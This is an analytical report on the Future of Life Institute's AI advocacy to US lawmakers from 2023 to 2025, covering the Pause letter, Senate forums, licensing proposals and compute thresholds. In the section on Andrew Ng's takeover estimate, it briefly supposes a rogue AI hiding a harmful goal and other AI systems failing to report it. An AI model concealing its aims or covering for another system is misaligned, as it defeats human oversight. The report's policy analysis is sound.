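# The Future of Life Institute's advocacy in the US Congress and state legislatures, 2023 to 2025

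## What is the Future of Life Institute, and how does an advocacy group act on American law?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit whose stated mission is to steer transformative technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting ..." (*About us*). Its main concern is artificial intelligence, but it also counts biotechnology and nuclear technology among them. The five members of its present board founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it in the early years.

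For most of its first decade, FLI focused on conferences, research grants, films and open letters. It brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The second meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a short code for the development of AI. Little of FLI's work in those years involved American legislatures. The exception in FLI's *Our history* is an August 2018 measure in which California's lawmakers unanimously endorsed the principles. The measure placed no duty on any company.

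### The March 2023 letter

FLI reached a much larger public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a "moratorium" if the companies could not agree on a pause quickly. (In the debates of 2025, "moratorium" instead meant a federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.) Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. Ordinary AI research could continue.

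The demand was difficult to put into practice because nobody can test the power of a system that does not exist yet. FLI answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regard the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a Pause could cover every run above some threshold. This amount, called *training compute*, is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that a developer uses to train a model. American proposals have often set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading data-centre chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take about four months.

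Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures ability only indirectly, so as training methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model that would once have needed a run above it. The same problem affects the term *frontier model*, which means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because statutes usually define it by training compute or cost. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but not by the end of 2025, while a fixed threshold continues to cover any model that exceeds it, regardless of age.

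Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Someone shared the text on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. FLI admitted this and tightened its checks. It also conceded that some genuine signatories did not agree with every line.

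Critics also objected that a halt would let other countries catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. FLI weakened the first argument by saying in the same document that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the Pause had lasted until those measures were ready, FLI could not have answered concerns about China by saying it was short.

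No company paused, and two months later FLI wrote in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), FLI nonetheless saw its urgency reflected in that year's congressional hearings. The hearings followed the letter, but they also followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have prompted senators' questions anyway, so the timing alone does not show how much the letter contributed.

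The rest of the letter was useful to FLI for longer than the Pause was. It listed steps for governments to take: create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, build a system of audits and certification, make someone liable for harm that AI causes, and pay for safety research. A handful of companies could have carried out a Pause by themselves, but only legislators can set up a regulator or rewrite liability law, so FLI turned to Congress and the state capitals.

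The most demanding idea FLI proposed there was *licensing*, a rule that a developer may not build or release a system until a government body has approved it. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it, and the company must keep monitoring for side effects afterwards. In its May 2023 statement, FLI proposed the same sequence for AI systems above a set level of capability, with the burden of proof on the developer.

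### The people who speak for FLI

Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI and physics, was FLI's President and public face throughout 2023–2025. Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the organisation as Executive Director. FLI's *Our people* now lists Tegmark as Founder and Chair and Aguirre as President and CEO, but doesn't say when their titles changed. The change probably happened between October 2025, when an AFP story in SpaceDaily still called Tegmark President, and 16 April 2026, when FLI used Aguirre's new title in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

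Three members of the policy staff matter in what follows, and again FLI publishes no appointment dates for them.

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch government adviser and diplomat, led the policy team. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists him as Policy Director, and SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as Director of Policy. He is now Global Director of Policy.

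Jason Van Beek, the institute's Chief Government Affairs Officer, handles its relations with Washington. He worked for many years for John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, including as his general counsel. According to *Jason Van Beek*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he came to the Senate in 2005 after Thune's 2004 campaign and later oversaw consumer protection policy while Thune chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

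Michael Kleinman, the institute's Head of U.S. Policy, came from Meta's AI policy team and had earlier worked at Amnesty International USA. He held the post by 3 October 2025, when he issued a statement on a new California law. Landon Klein, an earlier Director of U.S. Policy, had been principal consultant to the California Assembly's privacy committee, which analyses AI bills.

FLI hired people who had worked inside the institutions it wanted to influence. Of the 38 people on its staff list, 20 work on policy, including a Chief State Affairs Officer and a labour outreach organiser. The Futures team includes a liaison to American religious communities.

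### Congress and the states

A federal bill becomes law when the House of Representatives and the Senate both pass it and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. In 2023 and 2024, Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans controlled both from January 2025, but neither party held 60 Senate seats in these years, so the minority could block most bills. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed some narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against non-consensual intimate images, but no general AI law. The European Union has had one in force since August 2024.

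Legislators have two ways around the obstacle, and they tried both in 2025. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, passes nearly every year, so legislators try to attach unrelated provisions to it.

States can legislate without permission from Washington because they hold general power to protect their residents. In most states one party controls both chambers and the governorship, so a bill with that party's backing can pass in months. The most recent careful count is in *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for business clients. It found 136 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, up from 99 the year before.

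That figure is too low in one respect and too high in another. MultiState took the count in November, so it missed New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, which the governor signed in December, according to FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). But MultiState's definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes laws on study committees, driverless cars and money for teaching AI in schools. Only 26 of the 136 laws placed duties on private companies that build AI systems (developers) or use them in their business (deployers). Of these, 16 applied to deployers, and most were narrow, with five on healthcare, three on chatbots and one on food delivery. The broadest of the 26 was California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report on their safety practices but does not require them to get a license or permission before releasing a model.

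Federal law can override state law. This is called *preemption*, and it rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Usually a federal rule replaces the state ones. For example, Congress has set a national format for nutrition labels, and states may not require a different one. Congress can also forbid state rules without replacing them, as Republicans proposed in 2025 with a ten-year Moratorium on state AI laws. It was unclear whether the Moratorium would have covered Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people against digital imitations of their voice and likeness. If it had, singers in Tennessee would have lost the state's protection without gaining a federal one.

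Supporters of preemption argue that an AI model is the same product in every state, so California or Colorado ends up writing the rules for the whole country. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, made a version of this argument, although he had signed a broad AI law himself. State officials answer that Congress was offering no national rule, so a freeze on state laws would leave known harms unregulated. MultiState's figures partly support the states, since 26 laws, mostly about particular uses, are a much thinner patchwork than 136. The figures offer less support in the case of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to the largest developers wherever their customers live and are the kind of law FLI most wanted.

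In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to sue states or to attach conditions to some federal grants, but not to repeal a state statute. FLI called this order "fairly weak" without Congress.

### How an outside group acts on a bill

Only legislators can introduce a bill, amend it or vote on it. An advocacy group tries to change what they know and what they expect to gain or lose by their vote, using different methods at different stages of the legislative process.

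An advocacy group can write recommendations before a bill exists. Legislators' offices are small and few of their staff know much about AI, so they can copy a usable definition or threshold from a policy paper into a draft bill. FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a set of policy recommendations to accompany the letter, on 12 April 2023, three weeks after the letter came out. FLI also produces evidence that others can cite. For its AI Safety Index, launched in 2024, a panel of outside experts graded six AI companies and found that none had an adequate strategy for controlling the human-level systems they hoped to build. Legislators can cite the grades to argue that voluntary promises are not enough.

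Once a committee takes up the subject, its chair invites witnesses, who submit written statements for the public record and answer questions. Other sessions are closed, so members may speak more freely, but outsiders learn less about what anyone said. Tegmark spoke at one of these in October 2023, an AI Insight Forum in a series that Senator Chuck Schumer and colleagues convened. In April 2024 he briefed the House task force on AI about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. FLI says he was the first civil society leader to brief that group.

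Once a bill has a number and a sponsor, FLI can endorse it. A letter of support takes little effort and proves little by itself, but a long and varied list of supporters can reassure a nervous legislator that a yes vote will not leave them isolated, so FLI builds coalitions. It wrote a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice in October 2023, and its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes brought in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. By FLI's own assessment, that campaign played "an instrumental role" in supporting California's SB 1047, the safety bill that was FLI's main American effort in 2024. The governor vetoed the bill.

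Polls serve a similar purpose, since elected officials want to know whether a vote will hurt them. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) welcomed SB 53 and cited a figure that 82% of Republicans think there should be limits on what AI may do. However, people who agree with "limits" may not support a particular bill, and their answers depend heavily on how the pollster words the question.

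A group can also appeal to legislators' voters. An advertisement that urges viewers to call their senator about a bill is grassroots lobbying, while meeting with the senator's staff to ask for a vote is direct lobbying. Groups often hire firms for direct lobbying because a good lobbyist knows which member is undecided and when a committee will settle the text. FLI hired the law firm Dentons for work in Congress, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a page compiled from lobbying disclosures. Federal tax law lets a charity like FLI do both kinds of lobbying, within spending limits.

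## What did FLI tell the Senate in 2023 and 2024?

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". FLI published its own principles the same day in the name of Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, asked Congress to regulate advanced AI immediately and listed what effective oversight would include:

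1. legal and technical means for the federal government to halt at once the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4;
2. registration of large groups of computing resources, so that regulators can see who is building powerful systems;
3. a rigorous process for auditing these systems for risks and biases;
4. approval and a license before a developer deploys a powerful system, on condition that the developer proves it "safe, secure, and ethical";
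5. clear red lines around risks that nobody may run under any circumstances.

The halt was a stronger demand than FLI had made in March. The Pause letter asked companies to stop and governments to step in if they did not. No company had stopped, so Aguirre now wanted the federal government to have the power to stop them.

Aguirre did not speak at the hearing. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, put them under oath. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists only one outside document in its contents, a Wall Street Journal article about the workers who clean up ChatGPT, so a senator who relied on the official record would not have come across FLI's principles.

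Bengio and Russell had both signed the Pause letter, and Aguirre cited them by first name. In their opening remarks, Bengio asked for licenses and independent audits, Russell supported third-party testing, licensing and a national agency, and Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release. None of the three asked for a halt in those remarks, and FLI was close to alone in calling for one. Before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal had named licensing and independent audits as ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. FLI's statement came out the same day, so he is unlikely to have taken those ideas from it, and FLI was joining proposals on audits and licenses that were already under discussion.

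### The AI Insight Forums

FLI also addressed the Senate through the AI Insight Forums, which were separate from ordinary hearings. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Majority Leader, announced the forums in June 2023 and ran them with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer thought hearings were too slow for AI because members ask questions for five minutes each, on different issues, and the technology changes before they act. He wanted experts with opposing views to argue in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". He also said that committees would remain the "key drivers" of legislation.

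The nine forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* quoted Schumer as saying that senators and staff would "just listen", and he kept the press and the public out of the first forum. His June speech explains why he dropped five-minute rounds but not why he excluded reporters, since experts could have argued with one another on camera. Closed doors are usually defended as a way to encourage candour. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) gives this some support, finding that the format of the fourth forum let people speak more freely than at a hearing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

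Amodei and Bengio answered senators' questions in public and under oath at the July hearing, and anyone can read the transcript. Forum guests sent in written statements, which Schumer's office published, but outsiders know what they said aloud only from the organisers' summaries and from what guests told reporters. At the first forum, senators could not ask questions.

There is no sign that any FLI officer testified at a congressional hearing between 2023 and 2025. The transcripts of a June 2023 House science committee hearing on AI (Hendrix, 2023) and an April 2025 hearing on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) list no witnesses from FLI. Congress held many other hearings on AI, so these two and the July hearing are only a sample. FLI's own publicity is better evidence for the early part of the period. When FLI introduced Max Tegmark to reporters in May 2024, it mentioned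 the forum but no hearing, although it called his forum paper "written testimony". His briefing of the House task force on deepfakes a month earlier was not a hearing either.

### What Tegmark did at the second forum

Tegmark was one of 21 speakers at the second forum, on innovation, which was held on 24 October 2023. The others included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the president of the NAACP, and two former White House advisers, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The week before, Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to Miller to equate AI regulation with murder. The meeting lasted three hours, or less than nine minutes per speaker.

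Much of the discussion was about funding. Schumer told reporters that participants thought the government needed "at a minimum $32 billion" for AI research, according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023). When he asked whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding, everyone raised a hand.

Afterwards, Tegmark told TIME (Henshall, 2023) that it was good to see senators having the conversation but that they had to "actually pass some laws, now". He also said that another attendee shut him down when he tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence", which reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a film about officials who ignore an approaching comet. He gave a milder account in the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, saying that a fellow speaker had recommended that they leave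 the subject alone. Both versions come from Tegmark and neither article names the other speaker, so it's hard to know how sharp the exchange was.

The senators did have Tegmark's view in writing, since superintelligence was the main subject of his paper. Six weeks later Schumer raised the topic himself, opening the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Bengio and Russell were among the guests, but Tegmark was not.

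Tegmark also told the Examiner that superintelligence could arrive within three years, or by October 2026. In September 2026, FLI was still describing it as the goal of a race. This doesn't refute Tegmark, who said only that it could arrive by then, but his forecast was at the early end of those that senators heard. In July 2023, Bengio's worrying case was human-level AI in about five years.

### Tegmark's argument

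In a forum on innovation Tegmark argued that senators could regulate AI strictly and give up almost nothing. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, began by sorting AI systems into classes:

- *Narrow* systems do one task or work in one field.
- *Controllable general-purpose* systems handle many tasks at a level up to that of the brightest people, and perhaps beyond it in some fields.
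- *Uncontrollable* systems, or superintelligence, far exceed people at virtually every cognitive task and "therefore by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled by humans".

The weak point in Tegmark's argument is the phrase "by definition". He defines superintelligence by its ability, then treats the loss of control as part of its meaning. Whether people could control a system much more able than themselves is an engineering question that a definition can't settle. Russell told the July hearing that he had spent most of the past decade on this problem, and he expects researchers to develop provably safe AI eventually. Tegmark seems to allow for this too. He would refuse any license for uncontrollable AI until regulators were "absolutely certain" that they had adequate protocols to keep it in check, a condition nobody could ever meet if the systems were uncontrollable by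 definition.

Regulators would also have to know, before training starts, which class a system will belong to. FLI moved away from sharp classes within a year. In *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), its policy staff warned senators against assuming that risks begin only beyond a rigid threshold, because systems lie on a spectrum and risk rises with capability. This view is more plausible, but it makes Tegmark's offer harder to carry out, because he had asked senators to permit everything on one side of a line and forbid everything on the other.

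Tegmark then pointed to advances in medicine, biochemistry, transport and weather forecasting that came from narrow or controllable general-purpose systems. He wrote that "experts argue" that current AI, with further tuning and creative use, could deliver almost all the benefits people hope for from the technology and speed up growth for decades. He concluded that this would not require more powerful systems.

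He named no experts, and he mixed two claims. The first is that the systems of October 2023 were nearly enough. The second is that everything short of superintelligence would be enough, which is much easier to believe because his definition of controllable general-purpose AI includes systems as good as the best human scientists. He needed only the second claim, since he was not asking senators to freeze AI at the level of 2023.

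Tegmark told the senators that stopping short of superintelligence involved hardly any trade-off, but people who share his fears disagree about this. Russell estimated the value of AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant dimension at $14 quadrillion or more. Malo Bourgon, who wanted far tighter controls than Tegmark did, wrote that truly intelligent machines under human direction could automate discovery and make the world "radically more prosperous". If they are right, stopping short of superintelligence would postpone very large benefits, though a senator could still decide that the risk justifies the delay.

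### Does regulation protect innovation?

Tegmark ended with a historical argument. He said that Americans got convenient and safe air travel after Congress set up the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the country built the world's leading pharmaceutical industry after Congress set up the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The nuclear industry, in his account, had too little oversight. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown, the public turned against nuclear power, and new rules made plants too costly to build. Regulators authorised no new ones for more than 30 years. Tegmark argued that early regulation would spare the AI industry a similar disaster.

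Aviation and medicine are good evidence that strict approval and a successful industry can exist together. They are weaker evidence that approval caused the success, because Tegmark did not compare them with any country or industry that went without it. The comparison with drugs also has a practical problem. The FDA can demand clinical trials because researchers know how to run them, but Amodei had told the July hearing that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". FLI's policy staff conceded in 2024 that no established benchmark could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behaviour without extensive testing on many measures. If developers must prove safety with tools that don't exist yet, a licensing rule works as a ban until somebody invents them. FLI wanted that result for superintelligence, but it would be a serious drawback for the controllable systems that Tegmark wanted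 to keep.

The nuclear example is Tegmark's weakest support for licensing. Federal law had required a license to build and run a power reactor since the 1950s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the reactor that melted down. Tegmark fairly complained that oversight of materials, training and emergency procedures was inadequate, but this shows that a license can fail to prevent an accident. His best detail is that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which developed the defective mechanism, had already found the flaw and the company did not warn its customers. A duty to report known defects would have addressed that more directly than a license did.

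Tegmark also put too much of the industry's decline down to the accident, because the slump was well under way before it. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 but only a handful a year after 1974, all of which they later cancelled. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and construction costs were rising. After the accident, builders finished dozens of plants already under way, and nuclear output almost tripled between 1979 and 2000, so there was no "near-complete shuttering" of the industry. Tegmark is right about the 30 years without new authorisations, and the accident surely made a recovery harder.

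The nuclear example still supports a more modest and reasonable point, that rules written in a panic after a disaster may be worse for an industry than rules written calmly before one. Schumer had made much the same point in June, when he warned that without adequate guardrails people's fears could "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". The senators disagreed about how much regulation to accept, and the nuclear example was of little help in settling that.

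Tegmark closed with five recommendations, on licensing, cybersecurity, a federal regulator, liability and research funding. They did not include the power to halt all development beyond GPT-4, which had been first on Aguirre's list in July.

### Andrew Ng's case against regulating models

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who runs the venture firm AI Fund, made the clearest opposing case at the eighth forum on 6 December 2023. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) distinguishes a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thought governments should likewise regulate applications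 of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses and for products that reach more people. He called thresholds based on training compute flawed for the same reason.

Ng's analogy is flawed. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft engines as well as aircraft, because an engine failure can kill people whatever the aircraft is for. Ng and Tegmark disagree more deeply about where the danger comes from. For Ng, a model in a company's data centre is "essentially a piece of math" and does no harm until someone builds a product with it. Tegmark feared that a sufficiently capable system could cause harm that no user intended, in which case rules about products would come too late. In 2024 FLI added a more ordinary objection, that if schools, hospitals, banks and the army all use one general-purpose model, it is hard to say which sector's regulator is responsible for it. Ng's scheme does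 not adequately address that problem, although his call for more transparency from companies with many users would help.

Ng also used a calculation to argue against the fear of extinction. He assumed that an AI "takeover" within 100 years would require a leading system to go rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), other leading systems to fail to detect or stop it (less than 1%), and the rogue system to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

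Ng offered this as an illustration of method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. The method is sound if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, but his numbers look too low for that. A system able to form and pursue such a goal would probably also be better than today's at hiding it, and if other leading systems learned from similar data in similar ways, they might share the fault instead of reporting it. Putting 10% at every step gives 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's estimate. Nobody has data to show which figure is more accurate. Ng based his estimate for the first step on the good behaviour of the systems of 2023, while Tegmark and Bourgon were worried about later ones.

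Ng argued that licensing would help large companies "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors and open-source developers. This is a real drawback, and FLI's answer was to put the heaviest duties only on the most advanced systems, which small firms can't afford to train anyway. That protects start-ups that build their own small models better than start-ups that depend on a large model its developer has published for anyone to use, because Tegmark also wanted licenses to restrict such publication.

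Ng added that nonprofits have a financial incentive to "create phantoms" so they can raise funds to fight them. Russell made a similar charge against the other side, telling Miller that the guests who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Both incentives exist, but neither is much evidence of who is right.

### Bourgon's stronger demands

Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, reached a conclusion like Tegmark's about superintelligence without relying on a definition. Developers "grow" modern AI systems through training rather than designing them in detail, and can't explain why the resulting systems behave as they do. He expected developers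 to lose control if they built something smarter than people before they understood it, and he thought human extinction was the most likely outcome.

Bourgon wanted no one anywhere to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe, and he warned that the research might take generations. He did not argue that strict rules would be good for innovation. Tegmark's recommendations were all domestic, but Bourgon wanted a coalition of countries to agree not to build such systems and to use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries outside it. A registry would track the location, ownership and use of advanced chips. He also asked Congress to support work on an alliance that would confine all the most advanced AI hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

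Bourgon's programme is far more intrusive, but it addresses a problem that Tegmark passed over quickly. If the United States refuses licenses for superintelligence, a company in another country may build it anyway. Tegmark replied that "winning" such a race would be no victory, because the winner could not control the result either. That is a reason for Americans not to race, but it does not stop anyone else. Bourgon proposed a way to stop others, though it depended on what he himself called "unprecedented feats of global coordination".

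Bourgon asked for less than FLI did in the near term. Under Bourgon's proposal, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department until Congress could create a licensing office. The institute could stop development if the results amounted to a national security emergency. FLI's scheme would require developers, from the start, to prove a model safe before putting it on the market.

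### The Senate Roadmap

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", a set of recommendations to Senate committees usually known as the Senate Roadmap. They acknowledged the uncertainty around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, and encouraged committees to consider a regime based on what models can do. But their main approach was closer to Ng's, with requirements attached to high-risk uses.

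The next day, Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, applauded the four senators and said it was good that they had recognised the risks from AGI. However, he wanted "more action as soon as possible", though he did not mention committees, and complained that the United States was already far behind Europe.

FLI's policy staff made that complaint on 17 June in *Turning Vision into Action*, which offered ready-made recommendations for legislation. They feared that leaving committees to develop the frameworks would delay any law until it was too late, and that the November election would disrupt the Senate's priorities and personnel. They could also support their objection by quoting the Roadmap's introduction, which says the senators formed the working group because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee".

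However, FLI was objecting to a plan that had been public for a year. Schumer had said in June 2023 that committees would drive the legislation, and he repeated it when he opened the first forum. FLI was right about the election, which gave Republicans control of the Senate before any general AI law had passed. A bill drafted by Schumer's group would probably have done no better, because it would also have needed 60 votes.

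## Which laws did FLI ask Congress to pass?

FLI made its requests to federal lawmakers in three documents over fourteen months. The first, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), contains seven recommendations for governments everywhere. In October 2023, Tegmark gave senators five recommendations in his statement to the AI Insight Forum. *Turning Vision into Action*, FLI's June 2024 response to the Senate Roadmap, contains 37 under nine headings.

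| | April 2023 | October 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Certificate from an accredited outside auditor for general-purpose models, models that need a lot of training compute, and models likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing | Independent audit and license for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow systems in high-risk uses | Independent audit and license for general-purpose systems above any one of several thresholds |
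| Computing power | Risk assessment before a developer gets access to large amounts; identity checks on customers of chip and cloud suppliers | Registration of large purchases, leases and training runs | Advanced training only on chips that report their location and that have an emergency off-switch |
| Regulator | National agency that sets thresholds, audits and enforces | Central federal authority for general-purpose AI | Central federal authority that starts inside an existing department |
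| Liability | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems for critical functions | Liability for developers of advanced general-purpose systems, with no standard specified | Strict liability at the top, presumed negligence below it |
| Research money | At least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory for technical safety | More money for safety, testing and countermeasures, with no figure | Money for chip security, safe testing facilities and critical infrastructure, with no figure |

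FLI narrowed some of these demands over time. In April 2023 it wanted developers of every general-purpose AI system to face strict liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm whether or not they were careless. By June 2024 it wanted this only for the most advanced systems. It also dropped its only specific figure for research funding. FLI had defended that figure by estimating that only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, though it admitted that the estimate was probably low.

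FLI's approval proposals became more demanding. In April 2023 it proposed certificates from outside auditors, a system borrowed from the European Union's draft AI Act. It complained that the only American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was voluntary and let a company "accept" a risk that would fall on the public. By October, Tegmark also wanted a licensing requirement.

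FLI also changed when the government would step in. Under the April 2023 proposal, a developer would have to complete a risk assessment before using enough computing power to train a very large model. FLI chose this point because officials can monitor chips more easily than talent, data or algorithms. Tegmark also wanted auditors to review a developer's safety protocols before training. Under the 2024 paper, a developer would need a license only to distribute a model, so it could train a powerful one and use it in-house without a license. This is a gap, because Tegmark's main fear was a system that its own developer could not control. The paper does limit training in some ways, such as the rule about secure chips and a ban on training with the most dangerous biological research, but none of these limits requires anyone to judge whether the model is safe to build.

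### How the license would work

Under the 2024 design, a developer would submit a finished model to auditors before releasing it. The auditors would work for the government or be accredited by it, and would have no financial stake in the result. They could block the release if they found a significant unresolved risk to the public. A model that passed would receive a license, and monitoring would continue after release. Developers of weaker models could do some of the assessments themselves, but FLI did not want any company to vouch for the safety of its own highest-risk systems.

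Under FLI's rule, a developer would have to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. If auditors could not tell whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, the developer could not release it. If the government had to prove danger instead, the developer could. Auditors would often face this uncertainty because tests for dangerous abilities are immature, so the burden of proof would probably decide more cases than any other part of the design.

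FLI also wanted the developer to prove a "net public benefit", which is much harder to prove than safety. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects in patients with one disease. But a general-purpose model has many uses its developer never planned, and no trial could add up the gains and losses from all of them. Congress could drop this requirement and keep the rest of the design.

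FLI left open who would pay the accredited auditors. If developers choose and pay them, the auditors have a reason to please their customers, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Government auditors would avoid this problem, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire experts.

A central federal authority would run the scheme. It would regulate general-purpose systems itself and advise other agencies on AI in their own fields. A bank regulator, for example, would still oversee software that only evaluates loans. FLI suggested that Congress start the authority inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce to avoid the delay of building a new agency. FLI's precedent was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which began as a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more independence.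 That agency is a good precedent for starting inside a department but a weaker one for the authority's powers, because it mostly advises and coordinates, while FLI's authority would have to keep products off the market.

In 2023 FLI had adopted a proposal for such an agency that the economist Anton Korinek wrote for the Brookings Institution. Korinek proposed that the agency set the threshold for oversight, order assessments of a system's effects, enforce its findings and publish general lessons from them. FLI added a duty to record accidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person.

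### Which models would need a license?

The 2024 paper proposes requiring an audit and a license for any model that exceeds at least one of several thresholds. FLI's example figures are 10²⁵ operations of training compute, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 2 trillion tokens of training data (words or pieces of words). A high enough benchmark score would also count. FLI wanted several thresholds because a developer could design a model to stay just below a single one, or use a more efficient method to build a dangerous model with less compute.

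Two invented models show how the rule works. Alder has 150 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Birch has 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer, and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Training a conventional model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the parameters. Training Alder therefore took 6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 1.35 × 10²⁵ operations, and training Birch took about 4.8 × 10²³.

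| Test | Threshold | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLI) | 10²⁵ operations | Over | Under |
| Parameters (FLI) | 100 billion | Over | Under |
| Training tokens (FLI) | 2 trillion | Over | Over |
| Needs a license under FLI's rule? | Any one test | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute (2023 executive order) | 10²⁶ operations | Under | Under |

The last row refers to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which FLI's staff thought had set its threshold too high. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government but did not need permission to release a model. Neither Alder's developer nor Birch's would have had to report anything. FLI preferred 10²⁵ because the European Union had chosen that figure for its AI Act. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according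 to Future of Life Institute's *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*.

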